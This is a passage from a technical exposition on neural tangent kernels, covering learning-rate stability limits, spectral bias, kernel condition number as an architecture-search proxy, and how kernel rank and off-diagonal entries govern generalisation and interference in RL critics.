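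One step multiplies the error along eigenvector $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. The error shrinks if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which requires $0<\eta\lambda_i<2$. All the eigenvectors share one learning rate, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

If $\eta$ is between $1/\lambda_i$ and $2/\lambda_i$, the factor is negative and the predictions overshoot at every step, but by less each time. The overshoot grows at each step if $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda_i$.

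The 2 in this formula depends on the loss. Leaving the factor of 1/2 out of the squared loss doubles the gradient and lowers the limit to $1/\lambda_{\max}$. Keeping that factor but averaging the loss over $n$ inputs instead of summing raises the limit to $2n/\lambda_{\max}$. For other losses, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C^{1/2}KC^{1/2}$, the kernel weighted by the loss's second derivatives, and the limit holds only near the current outputs.

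If the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 0.01, the step size limit is 0.2. The table shows how many steps each part of the error takes to fall to 1% of its starting size.

| Eigenvalue | Factor at $\eta=0.1$ | Steps | Factor at $\eta=0.19$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44 | 0.81 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.9981 | 2,422 |

Raising the step size almost to the limit only halves the time the slowest part of the error takes to shrink. At $\eta=0.21$, the factor for the eigenvalue 10 is $-1.1$, so the error along its eigenvector grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps while the other two parts keep shrinking.

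Reducing the slowest part to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting size takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(\eta\lambda_{\min})$ steps. Since $\eta$ must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the number of steps is at least about $\tfrac12\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number. Here $\kappa=1{,}000$, so reducing the slowest part to 1% takes at least about 2,300 steps at any constant learning rate.

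Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the step-size limit on ten-layer networks, varying $\lambda_{\max}$ by changing the variance of the initial weights. They calculated the limit as $2/\lambda_{\max}$, but report that training failed at step sizes above twice that value. A different scaling of the loss would explain the factor of two, so the experiment supports a limit proportional to $1/\lambda_{\max}$ more strongly than it supports the constant 2. In ordinary networks $\lambda_{\max}$ often rises during training, so a limit computed at the start can be too high later.

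### Momentum, Adam and mini-batches

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. The error along an eigenvector then follows

$$c_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,c_t-\beta\,c_{t-1},$$

and the limit on the learning rate rises to $2(1+\beta)/\lambda_{\max}$. With $\beta=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, the part with eigenvalue 0.01 needs about 420 steps instead of 4,603, because successive steps in the same direction build up to roughly ten times the length. The parts with eigenvalues 10 and 1 now take about 90 steps each, since their errors swing back and forth around zero and lose only about 5% per step. Momentum therefore slows the fast parts and speeds up the slow one. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ are ideally tuned, the training time grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$ instead of $\kappa$.

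Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its loss gradient. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these scaling factors. Leaving momentum aside, the parameters move by $-\eta DJ^\top g$, so

$$\Delta f\approx-\eta\,JDJ^\top g.$$

The matrix $JDJ^\top$ takes the place of $K$. Its entries are inner products of the output gradients, after each gradient entry is multiplied by the square root of its scaling factor. The exact rank stays the same as long as all the factors are positive, but the condition number can change a lot. For example, suppose two inputs depend on separate parameters, with output gradients of 10 and 0.1 and equal errors. $K$ then has a condition number of 10,000, while $JDJ^\top$ has one of 100. With momentum at the usual 0.9 and $D$ held fixed, the limit on Adam's learning rate is 38 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $JDJ^\top$. The constant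 38 is ten times the one for ordinary momentum because Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them. In practice $D$ changes as the loss gradients change, so these formulas can't predict training far ahead.

A mini-batch step uses a random sample of the training inputs. If the loss is averaged over the batch, the expected step equals the full-data step, and the expected error shrinks by the same factors as before. But the safe learning rate can be lower. If some parameter setting fits every target exactly, a step on a single input $x$ moves the parameters closer to it only if $\eta<2/k(x,x)$. The full-data limit, $2n/\lambda_{\max}$, is at least 2 divided by the average of $k(x,x)$, because the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the trace.

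Noise in the targets adds a different problem. If every step's targets contain fresh noise of variance $s^2$, the error along each eigenvector settles into fluctuations with variance

$$s^2\,\frac{\eta\lambda}{2-\eta\lambda}.$$

In the example at $\eta=0.1$, this is $s^2$ for the eigenvalue 10, $0.05s^2$ for 1 and $0.0005s^2$ for 0.01. Predictions along the fast directions follow each step's noise, while predictions along the slow ones average it over thousands of steps. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise in the fast directions but proportionally slows learning in the slow ones.

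### What a training budget can reach

The cut-off from Prakash and colleagues can be used to count the directions that are learnable in a given number of steps. Shrinking a direction's error to a fraction $\gamma$ in $T$ steps requires roughly $\lambda\ge\ln(1/\gamma)/(\eta T)$. For $\gamma=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, the example has two learnable directions within 100 steps (a cut-off of 0.45) and three within 5,000 steps (a cut-off of 0.0092).

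If the learning rate is $1/\lambda_{\max}$, the condition becomes a relative threshold, $\lambda/\lambda_{\max}\ge\ln(1/\gamma)/T$. Counting the eigenvalues above 1% of the largest then means counting the directions that lose 90% of their error within about 230 steps. Most training runs are far longer. In reinforcement learning, a target network that refreshes every 10,000 steps keeps the targets fixed for only that long, so the threshold would be about 0.02% of the largest eigenvalue.

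The number of learnable directions usually grows much more slowly than the number of training steps. For example, if the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i^2$, learning twice as many directions takes four times as many steps.

Whether the slow directions matter depends on the targets. Write the initial error as $\sum_i c_iv_i$ again. After $T$ steps the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\tfrac12\sum_i c_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2T}.$$

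With the same three eigenvalues and $\eta=0.1$, the loss remaining after 100 steps depends on how much of the initial squared error lies along the slowest eigenvector, even when the kernel and condition number are the same. 0.8% of the loss remains if that share is 1%, compared with 74% if it is 90%.

Slow directions also need larger parameter changes. In the linearised model, the shortest parameter change that removes the error has squared length $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$. Removing an error of size 1 takes a parameter change of length about 0.3 if the error lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, and of length 10 if it lies along the one with eigenvalue 0.01. Since the linear approximation gets worse as the parameters move further, its predictions are least reliable for the slow directions.

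Even so, the approximation is useful for comparing tasks. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* finds that linear approximations of several networks can rank certain tasks by how hard they are for the networks to learn, even when the networks and their approximations perform very differently. The size of this performance gap depends on the architecture, the amount of data and the task.

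For classification, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measures how well the last layer's part of the kernel aligns with the labels. The alignment is high when inputs from the same class have more similar features than inputs from different classes. If the average features of the classes nearly coincide, the gradient for the output weights is small and those weights learn slowly.

### Spectral bias

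Spectral bias is a network's tendency to learn some patterns before others, typically smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. With a fixed kernel, this means the smooth patterns have larger eigenvalues.

Suppose that four inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, and that the kernel is 4 for an input with itself, 2 for neighbours and 1 for opposite inputs:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1&2\\2&4&2&1\\1&2&4&2\\2&1&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

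The constant pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 9. The patterns $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, which go up and down once around the circle, have eigenvalue 3. The alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, errors in the patterns with eigenvalues 9, 3 and 1 fall to 1% of their initial size after 2, 13 and 44 steps respectively. The alternating error shrinks most slowly because neighbouring inputs have similar gradients, so their contributions to the parameter step largely cancel when their errors have opposite signs.

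The same thing happens with any number of points evenly spaced on a circle if the kernel depends only on distance. The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalues fall faster with frequency when the kernel is smoother. For real inputs, which do not lie on a circle, a smooth target is one that has similar values at inputs with similar gradients. A critic has to learn a rapidly varying target when two states look nearly the same but one is just before a fall and the other is safe.

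Spectral bias can help when the targets are noisy. Noise that is independent across inputs spreads evenly over all the eigenvectors, while a smooth target lies mostly along the ones training fits fastest. Stopping early therefore learns most of the signal and leaves out much of the noise. With a condition number of 1, training fits the noise as fast as the signal.

### Well-conditioned networks that fail to generalise

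In 2019, Xiao and colleagues developed a theory of this conflict for very wide and very deep networks. The variances of the initial weights and biases determine how the difference between two similar inputs changes as they pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies a small difference by a factor that depends on $\chi$. Differences shrink when $\chi<1$, which physicists call the ordered phase, and grow when $\chi>1$, the chaotic phase.

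In the ordered phase, all inputs look alike after enough layers, so every kernel entry approaches the same value $p$. For $m$ inputs, one eigenvalue approaches $mp$. The others shrink like $l\chi^l$, where $l$ is the depth. The condition number therefore grows exponentially with depth, and deep networks in this phase take impractically long to train.

In the chaotic phase, even similar inputs become unrelated as depth $l$ grows. The diagonal entries of $K$ grow like $\chi^l$ while the off-diagonal entries stay finite. Relative to its diagonal, $K$ therefore approaches the identity, and its condition number approaches 1. Training gets easier with depth, but the learning rate has to fall exponentially to stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

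To see what happens on new data, train to convergence and average over random initialisations. The expected prediction on a new input $x$ is

$$k(x,X)\,K^{-1}y,$$

where $k(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. In the chaotic phase, this row stays finite while $K^{-1}$ shrinks like $\chi^{-l}$, so the prediction tends to zero for every new input. The network fits its training data perfectly and learns nothing that carries over to other inputs. In the ordered phase, the prediction keeps depending on the data at any depth, so a network that manages to fit its training set can still generalise.

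At $\chi=1$, the boundary between the two phases, predictions on new inputs fade only in proportion to $1/l$, and the condition number approaches $(m+2)/2$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. This limit is 7 for 12 inputs and 129 for 256, so condition numbers are comparable only between batches of the same size.

Xiao and colleagues also trained finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but generalisation improved. Average pooling, which combines features from across an image, raises the condition number in the ordered phase and at the boundary, yet networks with pooling often generalise better.

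A low condition number therefore shows only that gradient descent can fit the batch quickly. A critic with a condition number near 1 may have a nearly diagonal kernel matrix, in which case training on one state barely changes its value estimates for other states.

Some papers argue that better-conditioned kernels also generalise better. *Dextr* (Asthana, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the test loss whose main term is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2/(\lambda_{\min}N)}$ for $N$ training examples. When the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the sum of squares equals $N$, so the term reduces to a constant divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, however much data there is. The bound also assumes the worst case, that the whole target lies along the slowest eigenvector. A larger $\lambda_{\min}$ tightens the bound but does not necessarily lower the test loss.

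### Ranking untrained architectures by condition number

Neural architecture search designs networks automatically, and most of the computation goes into training the candidates. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) introduces TE-NAS, which ranks candidates without training them. It combines the condition number of the kernel at initialisation, a proxy for how easily the network trains, with the number of linear pieces in the network's function, a proxy for how complex a function it can represent.

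They tested the condition number on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 image classifiers whose accuracy after training is known. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and $-1$ if they disagree on every pair. They found $\tau=-0.42$ between the condition number and test accuracy, so, ties aside, the network with the lower condition number was more accurate in 71% of pairs. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports $-0.59$.

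These correlations did not carry over to other collections of networks. *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the result on NAS-Bench-201, then tested five other search spaces. There, $\tau$ was between 0.013 and 0.162, with the sign reversed so that positive values support the method. At best, the condition number picked the better network in 58% of pairs. Even on NAS-Bench-201, the correlation varied widely among networks of similar accuracy, which are the ones that need to be compared late in a search.

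Mok and colleagues attribute the failure to kernel drift in the first epochs of training. They propose measuring how well the kernel aligns with the labels after a little training. After one epoch, this alignment gave $\tau$ between 0.308 and 0.416 on the same five spaces. The comparison favours their measure, since the condition number came from untrained networks. But they also recomputed all the measures on NAS-Bench-201 after one to ten epochs, and only the alignment improved steadily, so training alone does not explain its advantage. This fits the loss formula above, in which the outcome depends on which eigenvectors the targets lie along. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found more generally that predictions from the infinite-width theory, including those about optimisation, did not hold in practical architectures of realistic width.

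Another problem is that much simpler measures do as well. *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of parameters ranks networks surprisingly well and that recent training-free measures largely rely on it. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) found no measure that consistently beat the number of parameters or of arithmetic operations. Most measures' correlation with accuracy also fell sharply among the most accurate 5% of networks. In one of the survey's searches, the condition number led to a network with 73.63% accuracy on ImageNet, the best of the training-free measures, but the search took 37 GPU hours. Counting operations reached 73.08% in 1.5 hours.

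For vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, the correlation nearly disappears. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers*, tested four kernel measures, including the condition number, on 100 architectures from each of two search spaces. On pure transformers, $\tau$ ranged from $-0.05$ to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. On hybrids with convolutional layers, it reached at most 0.14. They argue that the kernel mainly reflects how well a network learns low-frequency patterns, whereas transformers also rely on high-frequency ones. In support, they report that the correlations rose by 0.28 and 0.24 when they varied only the attention layers, which smooth their inputs. But varying only those layers also made the candidates more alike in every other respect, so the experiment does not isolate frequency as the cause.

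By 2025, researchers mostly treated the kernel condition number as a baseline to beat. In *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that training-free measures do not consistently beat parameter counts, and add that TE-NAS can rate only convolutional networks. Asthana and colleagues replace the kernel's condition number with that of each layer's feature maps, and combine it with a measure of how strongly the network's output curves. After searching on CIFAR-10 and training on ImageNet, they report an error of 24.6%, compared with 26.2% for TE-NAS.

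Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, list a TE-NAS error of 24.5% when the search itself uses ImageNet, so the search data can matter as much as the choice of measure. Their own score, which does not use the kernel, records which inputs in a small batch activate each unit and counts the distinct patterns. On 500 language transformers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with performance after training. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.65, higher than most of the other measures they tested.

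## What rank and off-diagonal entries say about separating inputs

Feature separation is the degree to which a network can change its output for one input without changing its output for another, as when a critic updates its value estimate for a single state. It depends on the kernel's rank and off-diagonal entries, and the condition number does not show it. Whether more separation is better depends on the targets.

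### Patterns that no small step can produce

To first order, a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ changes the outputs on a batch by $J\Delta\theta$. If $v$ is a null direction of the kernel $K=JJ^\top$, so that $Kv=0$, then $\|J^\top v\|^2=v^\top Kv=0$, and so $v\cdot(J\Delta\theta)=0$ for every $\Delta\theta$. No small parameter step can move the outputs along $v$, whatever the loss or optimiser. Researchers read the rank of $K$ as a measure of expressivity because it counts the independent patterns of output change that small steps can produce on the batch.

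A null direction can involve many inputs at once. Take three inputs whose gradients have length 1 and lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the kernel matrix for three inputs has 1 in each diagonal entry and $-0.5$ in every other entry. Its eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the null direction is $(1,1,1)$. Any small step leaves the sum of the three outputs unchanged, so the network cannot raise one output without lowering another. No two of these inputs are near copies, so looking for similar pairs would not reveal the problem.

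Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call the rank of $K$ the batch functional dimension, and its maximum over all batches the functional dimension. They give an example with one input, two hidden ReLU units, a ReLU output and seven parameters. At one parameter setting, the function is flat, then bends upwards, then bends again. Five numbers describe it (the positions of the two bends, two slopes and the height of the flat part), so the functional dimension is 5. The other two dimensions are redundant because, for each hidden unit, doubling the incoming weight and bias while halving the outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. At another setting, the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line. Two numbers describe it, so the functional dimension is 2. On a batch of inputs to the left of that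 bend, every gradient is zero, so the rank is 0.

Low rank therefore describes the network near its current parameters. The same architecture may be able to represent much more with other weights. Likewise, full rank means that a small change to the parameters can move the outputs in any direction, but it does not guarantee that the network can reach every set of targets.

Grigsby and colleagues also show that two parameter settings can compute exactly the same function and still have different functional dimensions. For example, a hidden ReLU unit may contribute nothing to the output because its outgoing weight is zero, in which case gradient descent can change that weight and bring the unit into use. It may also contribute nothing because its bias is so negative that it outputs zero on every input, in which case all its gradients are zero. The predictions and accuracy are the same in both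 cases, but the kernels differ.

In ReLU networks, the rank also depends on which units each input activates. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) bounds the rank of $J$ by the rank of a matrix that records these activations. If every input in the batch activates the same units, the network is an affine function of its $d$ input coordinates on that batch, and the rank is at most $d+1$. For such a batch from CartPole, a standard balancing task whose states consist of four numbers, the limit would be 5, even with 256 states and a million parameters.

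### Overlapping gradients and short gradients

Small eigenvalues are more common than exact zeros, and they have two causes. One is overlap, as in the earlier pair of near-duplicate inputs, whose gradients had a cosine of 0.99. If both gradients have length 1, a step on one input that moves its output by 1 moves the other output by 0.99. The eigenvalues are 1.99 for the pattern $(1,1)$ and 0.01 for $(1,-1)$, so gradient descent learns the difference between the two outputs 199 times more slowly than their average. Separating the inputs is still possible but takes a larger parameter change. The shortest change that raises the first output by 1 has length 1, or $1/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx7.1$ if the second output must stay fixed.

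Short gradients also produce small eigenvalues. The earlier perpendicular gradients, with lengths 10 and 0.1, fully separate their two inputs, yet their condition number is 10,000, fifty times that of the overlapping pair.

Eigenvalue spread therefore mixes overlap with differences in gradient length. Replacing the kernel entries with cosines removes the effect of length:

| Gradient lengths | Cosine | Condition number of the kernel | Condition number of the cosine matrix |
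|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 199 | 199 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.99 | about 500,000 | 199 |

Both numbers are worth reporting because the remedies differ. Rescaling can help with short gradients, but not with a pair of gradients that overlap.

The cosine hides an asymmetry, however. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, measure the influence of $x$ on $x'$ by

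$$\frac{k(x,x')}{k(x,x)}.$$

If a step on $x$ changes $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it changes $f(x')$ by $\varepsilon$ times this ratio. In the last row of the table, raising the output with the long gradient by 0.01 raises the other by about 0.0001, while raising the output with the short gradient by 0.01 raises the other by 0.99. A critic with such a pair of states could hardly correct the value of the short-gradient state without badly disturbing the other. For networks with several outputs, the ratio becomes the matrix product $K(x',x)\,K(x,x)^{-1}$, which maps a small change in the output vector at $x$ to the resulting change at $x'$.

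Charpiat and colleagues also prove that two inputs with identical gradients must have identical outputs if the network has a linear output layer. The gradient includes the last-layer activations, so equal gradients mean equal activations and therefore equal outputs. Inputs with identical outputs can still have different gradients. For example, a critic may assign the same value to two states for unrelated reasons, and training can then easily move the values apart.

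For more than two inputs, pairwise cosines are not enough, as the three gradients at 120 degrees show. If $K$ is invertible, a better measure of how separable input $i$ is from the rest of the batch is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K_{ii}\,(K^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

This is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component perpendicular to all the other gradients. It is 1 if holding the other outputs fixed doesn't increase the step needed to make a small change in output $i$, and close to 0 if changes in the other outputs almost determine the change in output $i$. It is about 2% for the pair with cosine 0.99, and it doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths.

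### How small the smallest eigenvalue can be

Theorists study the smallest eigenvalue because of a simple inequality. For half the summed squared error,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|^2=g^\top Kg\ \ge\ 2\lambda_{\min}\mathcal{L}.$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, the gradient can vanish only when the loss is zero. If $\lambda_{\min}$ stays above a positive constant throughout training, gradient flow reduces the loss exponentially.

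Infinitely wide networks have a positive $\lambda_{\min}$ for distinct inputs of unit length, as Jacot and colleagues proved, but it can be tiny. St-Arnaud and colleagues, who rely on this result for their reinforcement learning analysis, note that the condition number can still be high for large datasets. The two closest gradients in a batch set an upper limit:

$$\lambda_{\min}\le\tfrac12\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)-\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\|^2.$$

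This follows from applying $K$ to the pattern that raises output $i$ and lowers output $j$ by the same amount.

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, give bounds in terms of the distances between inputs. Their inputs have unit length and $d\ge3$ coordinates, and each lies at least $\delta$ from every other input and from its negative. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, its weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and its output carries the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability

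$$\frac{\delta^2}{d^3}\ \lesssim\ \lambda_{\min}\ \lesssim\ \delta',$$

where $\delta'$ is the smallest distance between two inputs. A width of order $nd^3/\delta^2$ is enough. The upper bound is proportional to the distance because two nearby inputs differ in the state of only a few ReLU units, and that number grows with the distance between them. For deeper networks whose layers narrow towards the output, the lower bound falls to order $\delta^4/d^3$.

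Under these bounds, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ falls as points crowd together. For $n$ points drawn uniformly at random from the sphere in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda_{\min}$ lies between roughly $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With $d = 5$, going from 100 to 10,000 points reduces the lower bound by a factor of 100 and the upper bound by a factor of 10. To keep $\lambda_{\min}$ from shrinking as $n$ increases, $d$ has to grow at least like $\log n$. Small eigenvalues are therefore hard to avoid when a large batch of states comes from a control task with only a few state variables.

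Stronger assumptions about the data allow narrower networks. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) show that a deep ReLU network needs only one layer with about $n$ units, up to logarithmic factors. This layer can be anywhere between input and output, and the others can be much narrower. The result requires the inputs to be independent samples from a distribution with a concentration property, which means that any function that does not change too steeply is close to its average on most samples. Gaussian data and points drawn uniformly from a sphere qualify, but consecutive states from one episode are not independent.

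Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, survey these and other bounds. One result they list, by Bombari and others, requires only that the product of two successive hidden widths exceed $n$ by a logarithmic factor, so about $\sqrt n$ units per layer can be enough. The guaranteed $\lambda_{\min}$ stays constant as the network widens in some results and grows with the width in others, because the papers scale their weights differently. Tsipory and colleagues also sharpen an existing bound for deep networks with smooth activations and replace the distance condition with the assumption that a kernel built from the first layer's random features has a positive smallest eigenvalue on the data.

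These lower bounds all concern randomly initialised networks. They give a baseline for a new critic, but they do not show that its kernel's smallest eigenvalue is still positive after a million updates.

### Generalisation and interference

If the errors on inputs $i$ and $j$ are $e_i$ and $e_j$, a training step on $j$ alone changes half the squared error on $i$ by about

$$-\eta\,K_{ij}\,e_i\,e_j.$$

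A gradient step on input $j$ reduces the error on input $i$ when $K_{ij}e_ie_j$ is positive and increases it when the product is negative. The kernel determines the size of this effect, but the effect's sign also depends on the errors.

Suppose a critic predicts a value of 5 for two states whose gradients have length 1 and cosine 0.99, and takes one gradient step on the first with $\eta=0.5$. If both true values are 6, the predictions become 5.5 and 5.495, so the error on the second state nearly halves without any training on that state. If the true values are 6 and 4, the predictions change in the same way, but the error on the second state grows from 1 to 1.495. The off-diagonal kernel entry is 0.99 in both cases, but it produces useful generalisation in the first and harmful interference in the second.

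With a diagonal kernel, training on one input does not change the outputs for others. Achiam and colleagues' reference case is a table with one parameter for each state-action pair, whose kernel is the identity matrix. Entries for pairs missing from the data keep their initial values. A neural network with a diagonal kernel would behave the same way. Its kernel would have full rank and separate inputs perfectly, but training would carry nothing over to new inputs. The networks deep in Xiao and colleagues' chaotic phase came close to this, with perfect training accuracy but test accuracy no better than guessing.

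Overlap also averages out noise. If several inputs have the same gradient but independent noise in their targets, the network can only fit their mean. With four such inputs, the standard deviation of the noise in the prediction is half that of a single target. Charpiat and colleagues came across this effect while training a network to align building maps with satellite photographs, using badly misaligned training maps. They trained the network, used it to realign its own training data, and repeated this for three rounds. The median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, and adding further noise to the original labels gave about the same final result. They attribute this to averaging over inputs that the network treats as similar, and use the kernel to estimate how many such inputs each image has.

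In very deep, wide ReLU networks, training may help predictions only on new inputs close to the training inputs. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that predictions on new inputs stay non-trivial as long as the depth is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where the dissimilarity $\delta$ is one minus the inputs' similarity after the first hidden layer. If the network is ten times deeper, the largest $\delta$ this guarantee covers is a hundred times smaller.

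Overlap is riskier in Q-learning, because the network's outputs also enter its targets. Achiam and colleagues describe two problems. In over-generalisation, large off-diagonal entries can make an update enlarge the errors overall, which violates the contraction condition behind their stability argument. In extrapolation error, state-action pairs missing from the replay buffer get their values only through overlap with other pairs, and bootstrapping spreads any mistakes. The two problems can reinforce each other. When overlap is strong, a slight upward bias in the missing pairs' values can raise the targets, which then raises those values further. When there is little overlap, the values stay near where they started, so the estimates are inaccurate but not necessarily unstable.

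St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Lyle and others, which found that good generalisation does not ensure low interference in TD learning. A critic's values for new observations depend strongly on its training data, and reducing large TD errors can cause significant interference.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) links the loss of kernel rank to highly correlated gradients, and links those gradients to churn, the change that a training step causes in outputs outside its batch. Strong correlation lowers the effective rank long before any direction becomes impossible to learn, so it matters which rank one measures. For example, if 256 gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, the kernel has one eigenvalue of 230.5 and 255 eigenvalues of 0.1. Its exact rank is still 256,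 but its effective rank is only 2.4.

### When low effective rank is a success

A classifier should treat images of the same class alike, and training tends to produce a kernel that reflects this. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) models such a kernel with three values, $a$ for an image with itself, $b$ for two images of the same class and $c$ for images of different classes, where $a>b>c\ge0$. If each class has $m$ images and there are $n$ in total, the matrix for each logit has only three distinct eigenvalues. The table shows them for ten classes of 20 images, with $a=1$, $b=0.9$ and $c=0.1$. Its last column gives how many steps it takes to reduce an error to 1% when the learning rate is $1/\lambda_{\max}$.

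| Pattern of outputs | Eigenvalue | Value | How many | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images move together | $a-b+m(b-c)+nc$ | 36.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classes move relative to each other | $a-b+m(b-c)$ | 16.1 | 9 | 8 |
| Images move relative to their class average | $a-b$ | 0.1 | 190 | 1,661 |

The effective rank is only about 17 out of a possible 200, and the condition number is 361. The kernel is still very well suited to the task, because the class labels lie entirely in the ten fast patterns and gradient descent learns them within eight steps. It learns the differences between images of the same class slowly, but the labels do not depend on those differences. Because $c$ is small, training on one class barely affects the others, a property called local elasticity.

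Seleznova and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets with a range of learning rates and initialisations. In the best-performing networks, the kernel aligned strongly with the labels. They measured alignment as the cosine between the kernel matrix and a matrix with 1 for pairs of images in the same class and 0 for other pairs, treating each matrix as one long vector. For the 200-image example, this cosine is 0.95, compared with 0.22 for a lookup table.

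Many of these networks also showed neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all images in a class converge to the same point. Others reached similar accuracy without it, so good performance does not require complete collapse. The three-value model is an idealisation, because kernel values in real networks vary a lot within each block and the theory assumes classes of equal size.

The same kernel's low effective rank, which helped on the old task, would slow learning if the labels changed. Suppose a new task assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each of the 200 images at random. On average, 95% of the squared length of the new label vector lies in the 190 slow patterns. If the kernel stays fixed, learning the new labels takes about 200 times as many steps as learning the old ones.

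### When low rank is degeneracy

Whether the network can recover depends on what caused the low rank. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes that gradient descent cannot undo by itself, frozen units and cloned units. Frozen units are saturated on every input, so they pass no gradient to their incoming weights. Cloned units share the same activations and the same backpropagated signals on every input. They therefore receive matching gradients and remain clones under gradient descent, with or without momentum, and under Adam.

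A large network can have a small kernel rank. For example, one can widen a network by copying its hidden units and dividing the outgoing weights among the copies. This multiplies each layer's contribution to the kernel by a positive constant, so the exact rank stays the same however many parameters the copies add.

To test whether clones persist, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, widened it in this way and continued training. The copies stayed together under ordinary gradient descent, but drifted apart with dropout, which switches off random units, or with noise added to the gradients. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers also left the cloned state after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it.

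They also argue that the compression that helps on the current task pushes a network towards these traps, and they include neural collapse among the causes. The cloning experiment does not test this claim, because it creates the copies deliberately. In the matrix of last-layer activations, collapse makes the rows for different inputs alike, while cloning makes the columns for different units alike. Both lower the rank on the batch, but after collapse, inputs from a new task may still produce distinct rows, whereas cloned columns stay identical on any input.

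Computing the rank on data from the new task therefore helps distinguish useful compression from degeneracy. Projecting the errors onto the kernel's eigenvectors provides a further check by showing what share of the error lies in patterns too slow to learn within the training budget. A critic has no class labels, but its TD errors can be used instead. These are best measured just after the targets change, for instance after a target network update. Late in training on fixed targets, even a healthy network's remaining errors lie mostly in slow patterns, because training has already removed the fast ones.

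## Check whether the kernel stays still during training

A kernel matrix from one checkpoint describes the next training step. It can also forecast the next ten thousand steps if the kernel changes little during them relative to the eigenvalues that matter for the forecast.

Suppose the targets are fixed and the learning rate is below the stability limit. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the kernel over $T$ steps, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of $K_t-K_0$. Each step then adds at most $\eta\delta\|e_0\|$ to the gap between the real errors and the forecast from $K_0$, and later steps do not amplify it. After $T$ steps the gap is at most

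$$\eta\,T\,\delta\,\|e_0\|.$$

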